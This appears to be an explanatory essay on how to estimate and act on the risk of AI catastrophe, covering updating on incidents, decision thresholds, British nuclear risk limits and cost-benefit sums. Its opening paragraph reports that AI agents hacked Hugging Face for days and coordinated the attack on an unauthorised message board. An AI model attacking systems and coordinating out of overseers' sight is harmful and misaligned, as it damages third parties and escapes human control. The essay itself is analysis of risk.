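METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that AI agents from OpenAI spent several days hacking Hugging Face in July 2026 and used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack. The attack killed nobody. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported it alongside the Delphi panel's estimates, which date from 2025 and so do not reflect the attack.

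How much an incident like this should change an estimate depends on how surprising it is. The rule is

new odds = old odds × (chance of the incident if AI will cause a catastrophe ÷ chance of the incident if it won't).

Suppose two people both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, or odds of 5 to 95, before learning that AI agents have attacked another company. One thinks such an attack is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe, so the odds become 15 to 95 and the estimate rises to about 14%. The other thinks careless testing would lead to such attacks sooner or later in either world. That makes the attack equally likely in both, so taking it into account leaves the estimate at 5%. A third person might lower their estimate if they think early, harmless failures are more common in worlds where companies learn from their mistakes.

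People can also react differently to the same event because they start from different estimates. Hickman imagines one person who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. An AI-enabled cyberattack then cuts off power across the United States for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises their estimate to one in a thousand. The second, who had thought it 80% likely, raises theirs only to 10.2%. The first person's numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000. Someone who starts at one in a million could rise to one in 10,000 at most after such an attack. But Hickman is right that people learn little from an event they already expected.

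Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit Earth from how often small ones do, because the frequency of impacts falls with size in a regular way. Nobody knows of a similar pattern for AI incidents, so researchers can't estimate the chance of a large one in the same way. People may also respond to a small incident in ways that make a large one less likely.

### Deciding with a range

An estimate can be useful for a decision without being accurate. If an engineer estimates the load on a bridge at 20 to 40 tonnes, and the bridge can carry 100, a better figure wouldn't change the decision. Similarly, a decision about AI needs a better estimate only if the range of plausible estimates crosses the point at which the decision would change.

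*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* compares its results with a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. Under many frameworks for managing risk, a chance that high would be "intolerable" and would probably trigger mandatory safety measures. The study cites American dam guidelines as examples, but cautions that 10% is a reference level rather than an objective limit.

The panel's average for dangerous capabilities was 21.5%. Half that figure would still be above the 10% limit, but a tenth of it would be far below. A decision based on the limit therefore requires the panel to be right to within a factor of about two, which nobody can show. The study's margin of error, 16.9% to 26.4%, reflects how much the average might vary with different panel members, not the possibility that such experts are wrong as a group.

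The estimates can be much less accurate and still support a decision if the limit is stricter. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the limits for British nuclear plants, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year is "unacceptable" and a risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between the two, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The next table applies these limits to estimates of the average person's yearly risk of dying because of AI.

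| Estimate | Yearly risk of death | Compared with the British nuclear limits |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | Above 1.05% | Over 100 times the "unacceptable" level |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament (extinction only) | 0.04% | 4 times the "unacceptable" level |
| Expert panel, 2026 | 0.008% to 0.08% | From just below the "unacceptable" level to 8 times as high |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament (extinction only) | 0.005% | Half the "unacceptable" level, but 50 times the "broadly acceptable" one |
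| Yann LeCun, if he means extinction within a century | Below 0.0001% | "Broadly acceptable" |

Under these limits, the risk needs reducing whether the experts' or the superforecasters' estimates are right. Their disagreement affects only whether the risk is high enough to be unacceptable. Someone who agrees with LeCun would draw neither conclusion. It is also debatable whether a limit for one power plant suits a technology that could bring far larger benefits and affect everyone at once.

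AI developers mostly don't set limits of this kind. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* explains that they usually require extra safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability. They don't have to state a probability, and people can test a model's abilities directly. But whoever picks the level still has to judge how dangerous a model at that level would be.

Cost matters as well. Suppose a safety measure would cost each American $100 over ten years and remove a tenth of the risk of dying because of AI. If a life is worth $10 million, the figure Jones used in his comparison with Covid-19, the measure is worth its cost when

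0.1 × risk over ten years × $10 million > $100,

which means a risk above 0.01%. The superforecasters' estimate comes to about 0.05% over ten years and the 2026 expert panel's to between 0.08% and 0.8%, so the measure passes on either. A measure that removed the same share of the risk but cost $5,000 per person would need a risk above 0.5%. Hubinger's estimate would justify it and the superforecasters' would not. On the expert panel's figures, it would depend on how many people the catastrophe killed.

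The tenth is also a judgement. A government would need a separate judgement for each measure, like those Williams and colleagues collected for safeguards against epidemics.
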